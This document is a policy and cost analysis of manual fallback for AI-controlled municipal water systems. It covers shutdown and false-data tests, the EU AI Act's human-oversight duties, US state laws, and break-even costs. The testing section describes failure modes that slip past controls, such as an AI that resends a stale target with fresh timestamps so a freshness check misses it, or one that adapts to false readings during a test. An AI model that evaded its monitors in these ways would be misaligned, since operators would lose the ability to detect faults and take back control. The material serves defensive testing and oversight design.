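The simplest test is to switch the AI off without telling the operators. In the town, the PLC should detect within 15 minutes that it has no fresh target and return to the fixed tower levels. The testers would record when the operator noticed and whether the operator knew what had changed. They should also try a harder version, in which the AI keeps sending the same target with a new timestamp. The PLC's check on the target's age won't detect this, so a person or a separate monitor must. With the target frozen at a safe 90%, the test could run for a whole day and cost the town only some cheap-rate electricity.

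Feeding the system false data is a more dangerous test. Suppose the testers add 250 cubic metres to the level reading that the AI and the PLC receive. At the start of the morning peak, the AI might let the tower fall to a reading of 950 cubic metres when it really holds 700. The tower would lose another 100 before the pump started and 300 more over the next three hours, leaving 300, well short of the 500 that firefighters need. A monitor with its own pressure sensor should step in before this happens, and the test checks whether it does.

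The town should run this test on a copy of the system first. The copy has to match the real controllers, or the result will be as doubtful as one from the Maeslant test environment. Staff can then repeat the test on the live system with a full tower, a small false offset and someone reading the gauge. If the AI keeps learning from its results, they should stop it from learning during the test, because it may otherwise adjust to the false readings.

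The town has to leave the AI off for longer to find out what else depends on it. A week would include any weekly reports and the change in demand at the weekend. Staff might use the AI's demand forecast to decide how much chlorine to order, or a second model at the treatment works might use it to set doses. Switching off the first model would then worsen the second model's decisions, although the second model's screen would show no fault. The town could list such links before the test and afterwards count how many it had missed.

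Operators' willingness to intervene should also be tested. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, some operators phoned a manager to ask if they were allowed to stop the AI. A trainer could have a simulated AI make an odd but harmless move and see whether the operator intervenes, asks permission or waits. Operators who stop it too early should not be blamed, since returning to fixed levels unnecessarily does the town little harm.

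An AI update can make some earlier test results invalid. Installing a new model doesn't change a selector's wiring, so the yearly switch tests remain valid. But the new model may respond differently to a false reading, and other programs may have started to use its output. Staff should therefore repeat the false-data test and recheck the list of dependencies after every significant update. If the supplier updates the model every month, the town needs a test that staff can finish in an afternoon.

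## What do laws and governments require?

Few utilities, if any, are legally required to switch off their AI and show that they can manage without it. A government can advise the example town to keep a manual fallback, require it to write a plan for one, or require it to prove that the plan works. A plan takes a few days to write and may then go unread, while proving that it works takes crews, overtime and some risk to the service. Most rules that require proof have nothing to do with AI, such as fire codes and the North American standards for restarting a grid. Rules for AI mostly just advise keeping a fallback or require a plan for one.

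### Advice from seven countries

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) with other US agencies and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is probably the most detailed official advice on the subject. Even when an AI is one of the tools, the agencies hold people responsible for functional safety, which means keeping equipment from harming people or property. This principle is not a liability rule, so it doesn't settle who would pay if a supplier's model emptied a town's water tower.

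The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning a process to a non-AI system, for example when the model's output falls below required standards of performance or safety. They also advise operators to add the new ways an AI can fail to their safety and incident procedures, including how staff bypass or replace it. Each operator chooses the numbers, so the town could follow the advice with a limit of 20% in its tower, even though the earlier calculation put the safe limit at 38%.

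Another recommendation is to keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them, such as the town's chlorine orders.

The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI or another system fails. The evidence on skill loss is mixed and doesn't support a much stronger warning. The agencies recommend maintaining ordinary operating skills and training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. For example, staff might notice that a pump is silent while the screen shows it running.

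They are firmest about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This is partly because these models can invent plausible but false information, and partly because developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Better models have probably weakened the first reason, and the second depends partly on settings. But an engineer would still find it hard to prove how such a model will respond to an untested situation.

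The advice on buying AI may be the most useful part for a small utility, because the utility has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than after. The agencies suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection, and specifying when the operator can turn off the AI features. Suppliers should also disclose which AI features a product contains and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

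All of this is voluntary, like the CI Fortify advice on isolation. The agencies "encourage" operators to act on it, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself. A court or regulator might one day use it to judge whether an operator took reasonable care. But the agencies note that most international AI standards were designed for office IT and that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions.

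### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for infrastructure AI don't apply yet, and they may not cover the town's model when they do. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The lawmakers' reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, is that a failure could endanger life on a large scale and disrupt society and the economy.

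The same recital describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a help page on the Act, also uses the fire alarm example.

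A model that monitors the town's water pressure for dangerous drops would probably be high-risk under this description. The model that fills the tower when electricity is cheap probably wouldn't be, because its purpose is to save money. But it could arguably be included too, because a bad target from it could leave the town without water, and the Act as passed in 2024 also defines a safety component as one whose failure endangers health, safety or property.

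The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) seem to favour the narrower reading. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway", with several conditions that a system must meet at once. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026 and has no formal timetable for adopting it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

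Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. These people must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Such an assignment would have settled the doubts that operators at Yokkaichi had about stopping the AI.

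But stopping an AI safely is only the first step of a fallback. Article 14 doesn't require the town to show that its pump will run in "hand" or that anyone is available to visit the sewage stations. Article 15 lets suppliers make a system robust through backups or fail-safe plans, so a second computer could satisfy the article.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, so the delay gives utilities 16 more months to install systems that may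 be exempt. It is unclear whether a routine monthly update to a model would count as a significant change.

### What Montana's law requires

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the few US laws specifically about AI that controls critical infrastructure. Some published descriptions of it are wrong because the first draft was much stricter than the law that passed.

As introduced by Senator Daniel Zolnikov, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) came close to defining manual fallback in law. It would have required anyone using AI to control a critical facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to review and test, every year, a policy that included a fallback for continuing operations without the AI.

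Legislators removed all of it. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the amendment, and the enacted text confirms it:

| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to disable the AI and return to human control | Required | Not mentioned |
| Plan for continuing without the AI | Required | Not mentioned |
| Risk management policy | Required | Required, after the AI is in use |
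| Yearly review and test | Required | Not mentioned |

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) retains one duty, to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes into account a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The section sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to send the policy to a regulator. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. Read literally, this might let a Montana water utility rely on a federal emergency plan that doesn't mention AI.

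Even this duty applies only to "critical" AI, which the Montana Legislature defined as a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the term for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it is uncertain whether setting a water tower's target level would qualify.

The law excludes many systems, including AI for narrow procedural tasks (the EU's Act has a similar exception), networking software and spreadsheets. The law also excludes systems that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language, provided their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A chatbot advising an operator on chlorine doses could therefore be exempt, even though the agencies' strongest warning is about language models.

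The act may also make stricter rules harder to pass. State and local restrictions on the use of computing must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. A city that wanted to require yearly tests of manual operation might have to show that nothing less restrictive would protect its water supply. It could probably do so, but the bill as introduced would have made the argument easier because it listed a return to human control as a compelling interest. The final version lists the risk management policy instead.

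*Right to compute moves forward in other states*, a 2026 commentary from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, still says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review. Those requirements were in the draft but are not in the law.

### Similar bills in other states

In the version that a House committee approved, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* requires operators to have a policy that conforms to a recognised framework, whereas Montana only requires them to consider one. The policy must be in place before the AI starts work or within a reasonable period afterwards. The bill doesn't require manual fallback. Both states' texts cite an AI standard numbered "4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that the Ohio drafters borrowed from Montana without checking.

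Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which promotes right-to-compute laws, report that South Carolina's bill would likewise require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law and went to further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

The California Assembly's *SB 833* describes a 2025 bill that would have required state agencies that run critical infrastructure to have a person monitor an AI in real time and approve its proposed actions. An AI that changes its settings every five minutes, as Google's cooling system did, would propose 288 actions a day. Approving them at a minute each would take nearly five hours, and the operator would probably soon stop reading them. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* that the bill stalled in the Assembly.

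Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, tried again in 2026 with a bill for electricity and gas companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) explains that the state's utility regulator would have had until 1 January 2028 to set standards for companies' use of AI. The standards would have required companies to disclose the AI models they used and to have a human approve any AI that is high-risk or affects safety. The regulator could also have banned a model that threatened safe, reliable or affordable service. The bill passed three committees, but on 28 May McNerney had it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

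Human approval is an override rather than a fallback, since it depends on the AI continuing to work. A less prominent part of SB 1011 might have done more for manual operation by barring companies from using AI to displace the employees they need for safe and reliable service. A fallback needs those employees, and a company that has let them go can't easily get them back during a failure. The bill's sponsors included several unions, which also have an interest in keeping jobs.

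### Rules that predate AI

Older rules don't depend on whether a court would call something AI, and some demand more than a document.

| Rule | What operators must have | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| US drinking water law (2018) | A risk assessment and an emergency plan | A certificate every five years that they have reviewed both |
| Norway's power preparedness regulation | Readiness to run installations by hand if the control system fails | Emergency exercises |
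| US nuclear design criteria | Controls outside the main control room that can shut down the reactor | A demonstration when the plant is new, then tests of the equipment |

America's Water Infrastructure Act requires drinking water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their automated systems, and plan how to respond. The town, which has 20,000 people, has until the end of 2026 to certify its latest emergency plan. It sends the certificate to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and keeps the plan. The law doesn't require a drill, so the town could certify an untested plan.

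The law is also written for attacks and natural hazards, which don't include a failed radio link, like Maple Plain's in July 2026, or an AI model that has drifted. A good plan would cover these failures anyway, because staff do much the same work whatever stopped the pump.

Norway's regulation comes closest to a general duty of manual fallback. Power companies must prepare for losing their control system and be able to operate by hand. A second control room alone doesn't meet this duty if the same fault would disable both. The duty suits a country with many hydroelectric plants better than one that relies on thousands of small solar farms, because staff can often work a hydroelectric plant's gates and breakers on site. Exercises vary in realism, and an emergency exercise doesn't have to involve every installation.

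The nuclear rule is the most specific of the three. Equipment outside the control room must be able to shut the reactor down promptly and keep it safe, and it must be possible to cool the reactor fully later using suitable procedures. The start-up demonstration checks this with a real crew. The rule doesn't require the plant to keep supplying electricity. A water utility can't satisfy its customers by shutting down safely, so copying the nuclear rule would leave out the harder part of its job, which is to keep supplying water.

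### Idaho's funding rule

Idaho uses its grants and loans for water projects to promote manual controls and physical limits. The state's environment department worked with Idaho National Laboratory to include cyber-informed engineering, a method of designing out the worst consequences of an attack, in this funding. Wright told Congress that 66% of the projects funded for 2026 and 85% of those funded for 2027 committed to use the method.

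A third of the 2026 projects evidently got money without making the commitment, so the funding encourages it but doesn't strictly require it. The percentages count only commitments, and don't show how many utilities later installed a float switch or a smaller dosing pump, or whether anyone has tested one.

The best feature of Idaho's approach is its timing, because a selector that bypasses the controller adds little to the cost of a new panel but may need a separate project later. Wright says EPA singled out Idaho's programme in October 2025 guidance for emphasising engineered controls, and suggests that EPA encourage other states to follow. However, a loan programme reaches only utilities that are building something, so it would miss a town with no project planned for ten years.

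### Who is left out

US federal law requires an emergency plan only from community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and most serve fewer. Braham, Minnesota, where attackers stopped the well in July 2026, has about 1,700 people, so its water system is exempt. The exemption is understandable because a plan takes a larger share of a two-person department's time, but these small utilities are also the least able to call in extra crews.

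Another gap is that the 2018 law covers drinking water but not sewage. The town must plan for the loss of its pump and treatment works, but not for the loss of its 12 sewage stations, where it has only two hours. State permits often contain rules on backup power and overflows, though these vary.

Suppliers have few duties in the United States. Wright notes that outside engineering firms and integrators operate and support many water systems, and wants federal programmes to reach them as well. The 2018 law puts its duty on the utility. If a town's contractor rewires every selector through the PLC, the town still certifies the emergency plan, and it may not know about the change. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, regulates only large AI developers, and only for catastrophic risks, so it doesn't cover a small company selling a pump-scheduling model. The EU's AI Act is stronger here because it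 places design duties on suppliers of products that count as high-risk.

### Should manual fallback be compulsory?

The best reason for a mandate is that customers can't switch to another water company if theirs neglects its manual controls, and they can't inspect the controls themselves. A utility that adopts AI also keeps the savings on power and staff, while much of the harm from a failure falls on residents and on towns downstream. Voluntary advice does little to change that. McNerney argued for SB 1011 on similar grounds, saying that unchecked AI could cause equipment failures and outages for thousands of people.

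The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1011, saying its definition of AI was so broad that it would cover decades-old control systems. This criticism is fair, since even US and Australian security agencies count simple PLC logic as AI. Public power companies objected that they would have to write a policy even if they used no AI. Other critics doubted that the regulator had the expertise. Legislative staff estimated that the regulator's own costs would probably be several hundred thousand dollars a year or more, which customers would pay.

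Supporting a right to compute needn't rule out a duty to keep a manual fallback. Supporters of the right object to rules that make people ask permission before using software, but Barkley and Chinault accept that lawmakers can require human override mechanisms where AI runs critical infrastructure "without undermining the broader right". On that view, Montana could have kept its original clause.

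In March 2023 EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri challenged this requirement in court, with support from two water industry associations, and EPA withdrew it that October. The dispute was partly about EPA's legal power to make such a rule and partly about cost. The American Water Works Association, one of the challengers, has since favoured standards written by an industry body under EPA's supervision, similar to the system used for the North American grid.

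A rule about results would avoid some of these problems. A state could require each utility to show, once a year, that it can maintain minimum service for 24 hours without SCADA or any supervisory AI. The rule would not need a precise definition of AI, and a utility that uses none would have an easier test. The regulator would check water pressure, chlorine and the number of crews, which it already understands, instead of judging a model. The test would also reveal whether a utility that bought a sound AI has since lost the staff who could do its work.

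Braham could not run such a test unless the state paid for help or let small towns share crews. Exempting small towns leaves the gap open, but requiring them to run the test without funding would mostly produce paperwork. Larger utilities could start with a single site and work up to the full 24 hours. Lawmakers should also exempt functions that are too fast for people to perform, such as the protective relays on a power grid.

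## What does manual fallback cost, and when is it not worth keeping?

Most of the cost of manual fallback is people's time. A selector switch lasts for decades, but somebody has to stay in practice and live close enough to turn it. The costs below are for the example town's water pump and treatment works. The prices are assumptions, except for labour, which is based on FEMA's *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023). The US disaster agency uses the values in this report to judge projects, including $40.23 for an hour of work, the average cost to a private employer.

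| Cost | Assumption | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and a pressure gauge | $24,000 of equipment lasting 20 years, plus $1,000 a year for upkeep | 2,200 |
| A second operator on call | 128 hours a week at $4 an hour | 26,600 |
| Practice | Five operators, 24 hours each, at $40 an hour | 4,800 |
| One 24-hour test | 48 extra hours of work at an overtime rate of $60 | 2,900 |
| Mistakes during practice and tests | One day without water every 1,000 years | 2,800 |
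| AI savings given up | 10% of the pump's electricity bill | 3,700 |
| Total | | 43,000 |

The last cost is electricity, because a town that relies on people has to keep its tower fuller. The pump uses about 307,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $37,000 at 12 cents each. Even if the town gave up everything the AI saves on electricity, it would lose far less than it pays the second operator.

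### What automation saves

Automation saves the town much more than the fallback costs. Without alarms or remote control, a crew of two would have to tour the 12 sewage stations day and night. That is about 17,500 hours of work a year, or $700,000.

The savings from AI are smaller and less certain. Few of the published figures are independent measurements.

| Where | Reported saving | Where the figure comes from |
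|---|---|---|
| AI cooling control in two buildings | 9% and 13% of energy | Live trials by the developers |
| AI cooling control at Google's data centres | 12%, later about 30% | Google |
| AI control at the Yokkaichi chemical plant | About 40% of steam, compared with manual control | The plant's owner, in an article sponsored by the supplier |
| Early AI at the Cuxhaven sewage works | 30% of aeration energy | A supplier's case study |
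| RLCore's AI at one water customer | 15% to 20% of the power bill | The supplier's simulation |
| New water plant in Arkansas City | Up to 20% of running and maintenance costs | An estimate |
| AI outage checks on California's grid | Some of the 40 hours analysts spend on each day of outages | The supplier |

The Arkansas City estimate concerns the "advanced technology" in a plant that cost $22 million, according to Dark Reading. New pumps and filters also save money, so automation might not account for all of a 20% saving even if somebody had measured one. *WaterAdmin* (2026) describes AI agents that steadied pressure and reduced energy use in a water network, but only in a simulation.

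Testing AI control in only part of a building can overstate the savings, even when the meters are accurate. If an AI lets one floor warm up in summer, heat flows to the floors above and below, and their ordinary controls use more energy to remove it. That extra energy use offsets part of the saving shown on the trial floor's meter. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) and *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026) both warn about this kind of trial. A manager deciding whether to give up some AI savings for a safer fallback should therefore ask how much of the building the trial covered.

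### The break-even rule

A fallback is worth keeping if its yearly cost is less than the yearly chance of needing it multiplied by the loss it avoids:

*C* < *p* × *s* × *L*

Here *C* is the yearly cost, *p* is the yearly chance of an outage that the fallback could prevent, *s* is the chance that the fallback works, and *L* is the loss from the outage.

FEMA values a day without drinking water at $138 a person, of which $74 is the loss to residents and $64 the loss to economic activity. For 20,000 people, that comes to $2.76 million a day. Suppose the town would otherwise have no water for three days, so *L* is $8.28 million, and the fallback works nine times in ten. The break-even chance is then

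*p* = 43,000 / (0.9 × 8,280,000) = 0.58% a year,

or once in 173 years. If the town expects to need the fallback more often than that, it should keep it.

Attacks like those of July 2026 don't reach that level for an average utility. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems that month, and NPR puts the number of US water and wastewater systems at more than 150,000. That is roughly one in 1,500, and most of the targeted systems would not have lost water for three days. The risk is much higher for a utility with a controller on the open internet, and the fallback also helps after a lightning strike, a failed radio link or a bad software update. Together, these causes only have to produce one three-day outage in 173 years. That seems likely enough in a town that depends on one distant contractor, but much less likely in one with a spare controller and somebody who can install it.

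Some parts of the fallback are also better value than others. Suppose the switches, the practice and the operator already on call give a 60% chance of success. They cost $9,800 a year, including the risk of mistakes, and are worth keeping if the town needs them at least once in about 500 years. The other $33,200 a year raises the chance of success from 60% to 90%, and is worth spending only if the town needs the fallback at least once in 75 years. A small utility can therefore reasonably keep the switches and the practice without paying for a second operator.

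### How reliable is $138 a day?

FEMA can't observe what residents would pay to avoid losing their water, so it infers this from how they respond to ordinary price changes. Its formula is equivalent to

*W* = (*e* / (1 − *e*)) × *PQ* × [(*Q* / *B*)^((1 − *e*)/*e*) − 1]

*P* is the price of water, $6.13 per 1,000 gallons, and *Q* is normal use, 160 gallons a day. *B* is the minimum for drinking and basic sanitation, 6.6 gallons. The elasticity *e* is 0.41, so people use about 0.41% less water when the price rises by 1%. The result is about $66 a day, and FEMA adds $8 for bottled water.

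The formula is very sensitive to *B*, because it puts a very high value on the last few gallons. If the minimum were 13.2 gallons, which allows for bathing and cooking, the $66 would fall to $24. Even with the allowance for bottled water doubled, the total would be $104 instead of $138, and the break-even chance would rise to 0.76%, or once in 131 years. That change is modest given how uncertain the chance of an outage is.

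US Water Alliance's *Day of Action* puts the loss at $209 a day for an average household, close to the total of about $186 for a household of 2.5 people based on FEMA's figure for residents. The alliance campaigns for spending on water, so its estimate is only mild support for FEMA's. FEMA's $138 figure was $93 in 2009 and has risen at every update since. It may already be out of date, because FEMA's *Resources to Support Benefit-Cost Analysis* lists a newer edition of the values.

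FEMA's formula also suggests that a poor fallback can be worth nearly as much to residents as a good one. If the town supplied its planned minimum of 125 litres (33 gallons) a person, each resident would lose about $6 a day, compared with $66 if they had almost no water. Businesses would still lose most of their $64 if the town cut them off.

### If many towns fail at once

The calculation changes when a failure is widespread. A fallback that relies on neighbours is less likely to work, and a town with no fallback goes without water for longer because contractors and spare parts are scarce.

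| Situation | Chance the fallback works | Outage it could prevent | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town fails alone | 90% | 3 days | Once in 173 years |
| The town fails alone, and a contractor is quick | 90% | 4 hours | Once in 10 years |
| Many towns fail, and this one relies on borrowed staff | 30% | 3 days | Once in 58 years |
| Many towns fail, this one has its own staff, and repairs are slow | 90% | 9 days | Once in 520 years |

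A fallback that a town can staff itself is most valuable in a widespread failure, when one that depends on neighbours may be least valuable. Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told NPR after the July attacks that he couldn't recall "this many targets at once with operational impact".

This still doesn't justify a large permanent staff. Raising the chance of success from 30% to 90% in a nine-day outage would avoid an average of $14.9 million in losses. One more full-time operator costs about $83,000 a year, so hiring one just for this purpose is worthwhile only if a town expects such a failure at least once in 180 years. An operator who also does useful work the rest of the time is much easier to justify.

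Nine days is long compared with the outages of July 2026, which lasted hours, but some outages have lasted longer. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites disasters in Mississippi in 2022 and North Carolina in 2024 that left residents without drinking water for weeks. Switches and operators can't replace a damaged treatment works or broken pipes, so the town shouldn't count all of such an outage as avoidable.

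### Why a utility may keep too little

The public bears nearly all of the loss. At FEMA's figures for price and use, a utility loses about $1 in sales for each person without water for a day, while the community loses $138. If the town's utility counted only its lost sales, a three-day outage would cost it about $59,000, and the fallback would break even only if the utility needed it in four years out of five. A city-owned utility has to answer to the residents who lose the other $137, so it has some reason to count their losses too. But much of the damage never appears in its accounts. For example, Moneywise reports that homeowners usually pay for the damage when a water main bursts, because the city is liable only for repairing its own pipes.

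Managers also have little reason to keep a fallback for rare failures. If the town needs its fallback once in 173 years, a manager who abolishes it and stays four more years has about a 98% chance of leaving before it is needed, while the $172,000 saving shows up in the budget straight away.

US grant rules also make long-lived protection harder to justify. FEMA adopted a discount rate of 3.1% for its cost-benefit analyses, but Tidal Basin (2026), a disaster-recovery consultancy, says the rate returned to 7% after federal changes in 2025. Avoiding a loss of $1 every year for 50 years is worth about $25 today at 3.1%, but $14 at 7%. The higher rate greatly weakens the case for a new water tower, which the town pays for at the start, but has little effect on the case for practice or on-call pay, where the cost and the benefit fall in the same year.

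FEMA's method would also give little credit to a switch that helps mainly after a cyberattack or a software fault, because the method measures losses from natural hazards. *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Backup Power Projects*, guidance from state emergency managers at the Washington Military Department, explains that the analysis compares those losses before and after a project.

Unused equipment also looks like waste when other work is visibly overdue. Circle of Blue's *Climate Emergencies Are Breaking Water Utilities* cites an estimate that US drinking water, wastewater and stormwater systems need $168 billion of capital spending a year. A council that has to choose between a leaking main and a selector nobody has used since its last test will usually repair the main. That may well be the right choice, because the main is already leaking and the selector may never be needed.

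### The case against keeping more

A manual fallback may give false reassurance. If the town believes that its fallback works nine times in ten when the true figure is three in ten, it overstates the fallback's value threefold and may put off other protection as a result. The Washington Military Department's *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Seismic Risk Mitigation* describes a similar mistake with earthquakes. Strengthening one part of a water system helps much less if the same earthquake breaks the other parts.

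FEMA more realistically accounts for the chance that a generator fails or runs out of fuel. By default, it assumes that customers still lose service for one day every 181 years after a utility installs a generator. In the example town, that remaining risk would cost about $15,000 a year.

People may also run the service worse than the automation did. The chlorine dose may swing, and the energy bill will probably rise. Running the sewage stations by hand takes 24 people a day, which costs about $7,700 before overtime. A utility that is very ready to switch to manual operation may do so when disconnecting a few screens would have been enough.

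A more serious objection is that the money might do more good if the town spent it on prevention. Suppose attacks alone give the town a 1% chance each year of a three-day outage. The full fallback is then worth about $75,000 a year, well above its cost of $43,000. But suppose the town can also spend $5,000 a year to take its controllers off the open internet and keep them off, which cuts the chance to 0.2%. This avoids $66,000 a year in expected losses. The full fallback is then worth only $15,000 a year against attacks, much less than it costs. The switches and practice alone would roughly break even.

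The town should therefore take the cheap preventive measures first and then recalculate what the fallback is worth. It shouldn't assume that these measures prevent every failure, because disconnecting a modem doesn't stop a controller from failing by itself.

A manual fallback isn't worth keeping for functions that people are too slow to perform, such as those of protective relays. It is also unnecessary for some functions whose failure does little harm. An AI that reduces an office's ventilation bill can fail for a week with little harm if an ordinary timer takes over, so nobody needs to practise setting the dampers by hand, though this reasoning doesn't extend to the same building's smoke controls.

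### What else the money could buy

For the sewage stations, a simple automatic fallback is better than people. Float switches at all 12 stations might cost $18,000. Running the pumps by hand takes 24 people a day, but with the switches six can check the stations, which saves $5,760 a day. The switches would pay for themselves in just over three days of use. Switches work best where harm comes quickly and one measurement is enough to decide what to do, while people are better where somebody has to weigh several signs, as with chlorine in muddy water.

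Larger storage is the most dependable option, because water in a tower flows downhill whatever has failed, but it is expensive. At an assumed $1,000 a cubic metre, a second tower the size of the first would cost $2.5 million, or about $180,000 a year over 50 years at 7%. It would give the town another 12 hours of water. If it only prevented 12-hour outages, the town would have to expect one about every eight years to justify the cost. Storage is better than manual operation where nobody can reach the pump in time and most failures are short, as in northern Clayton County, but it can't replace manual operation in an outage of several days.

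A spare controller kept offline is cheap, and unlike a backup that is always running, it can't be attacked over the network while in storage. If a technician can install it within three hours, the town may hardly need to pump by hand. The spare is better than manual operation when one controller has failed or an intruder has locked it, but worse when the fault is in the program or the technician connects the spare to the same unprotected modem.

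Rapid rebuilding is more useful the longer the failure would otherwise last. Each day cut from a town-wide outage is worth $2.76 million by FEMA's valuation. But the town still needs float switches, people or stored water for the two and a half days its technicians take to rebuild all 13 controllers.

Shared regional crews suit failures that affect one town at a time. Ten towns could share a full-time crew of two for about $17,000 a year each in wages, compared with $26,600 for each town to keep its own second operator. If each town had a three-day failure once in 50 years, the chance that a given failure would overlap with one in another town would be about one in 340. The crew might take two hours to arrive, which is acceptable for a pump with a water tower above it but too slow for a sewage station.

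If all ten towns were attacked at once, the crew could be in only one of them at a time. NPR describes Project Franklin, a pilot scheme that helps rural water utilities prepare for attacks by sending them volunteer security specialists. One of those utilities, in Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators. Volunteers can find an exposed modem months before an attack, but during one the two operators would have to run the pumps. For a utility that small, float switches and a simple selector are probably a better use of money than a larger share in a regional crew.
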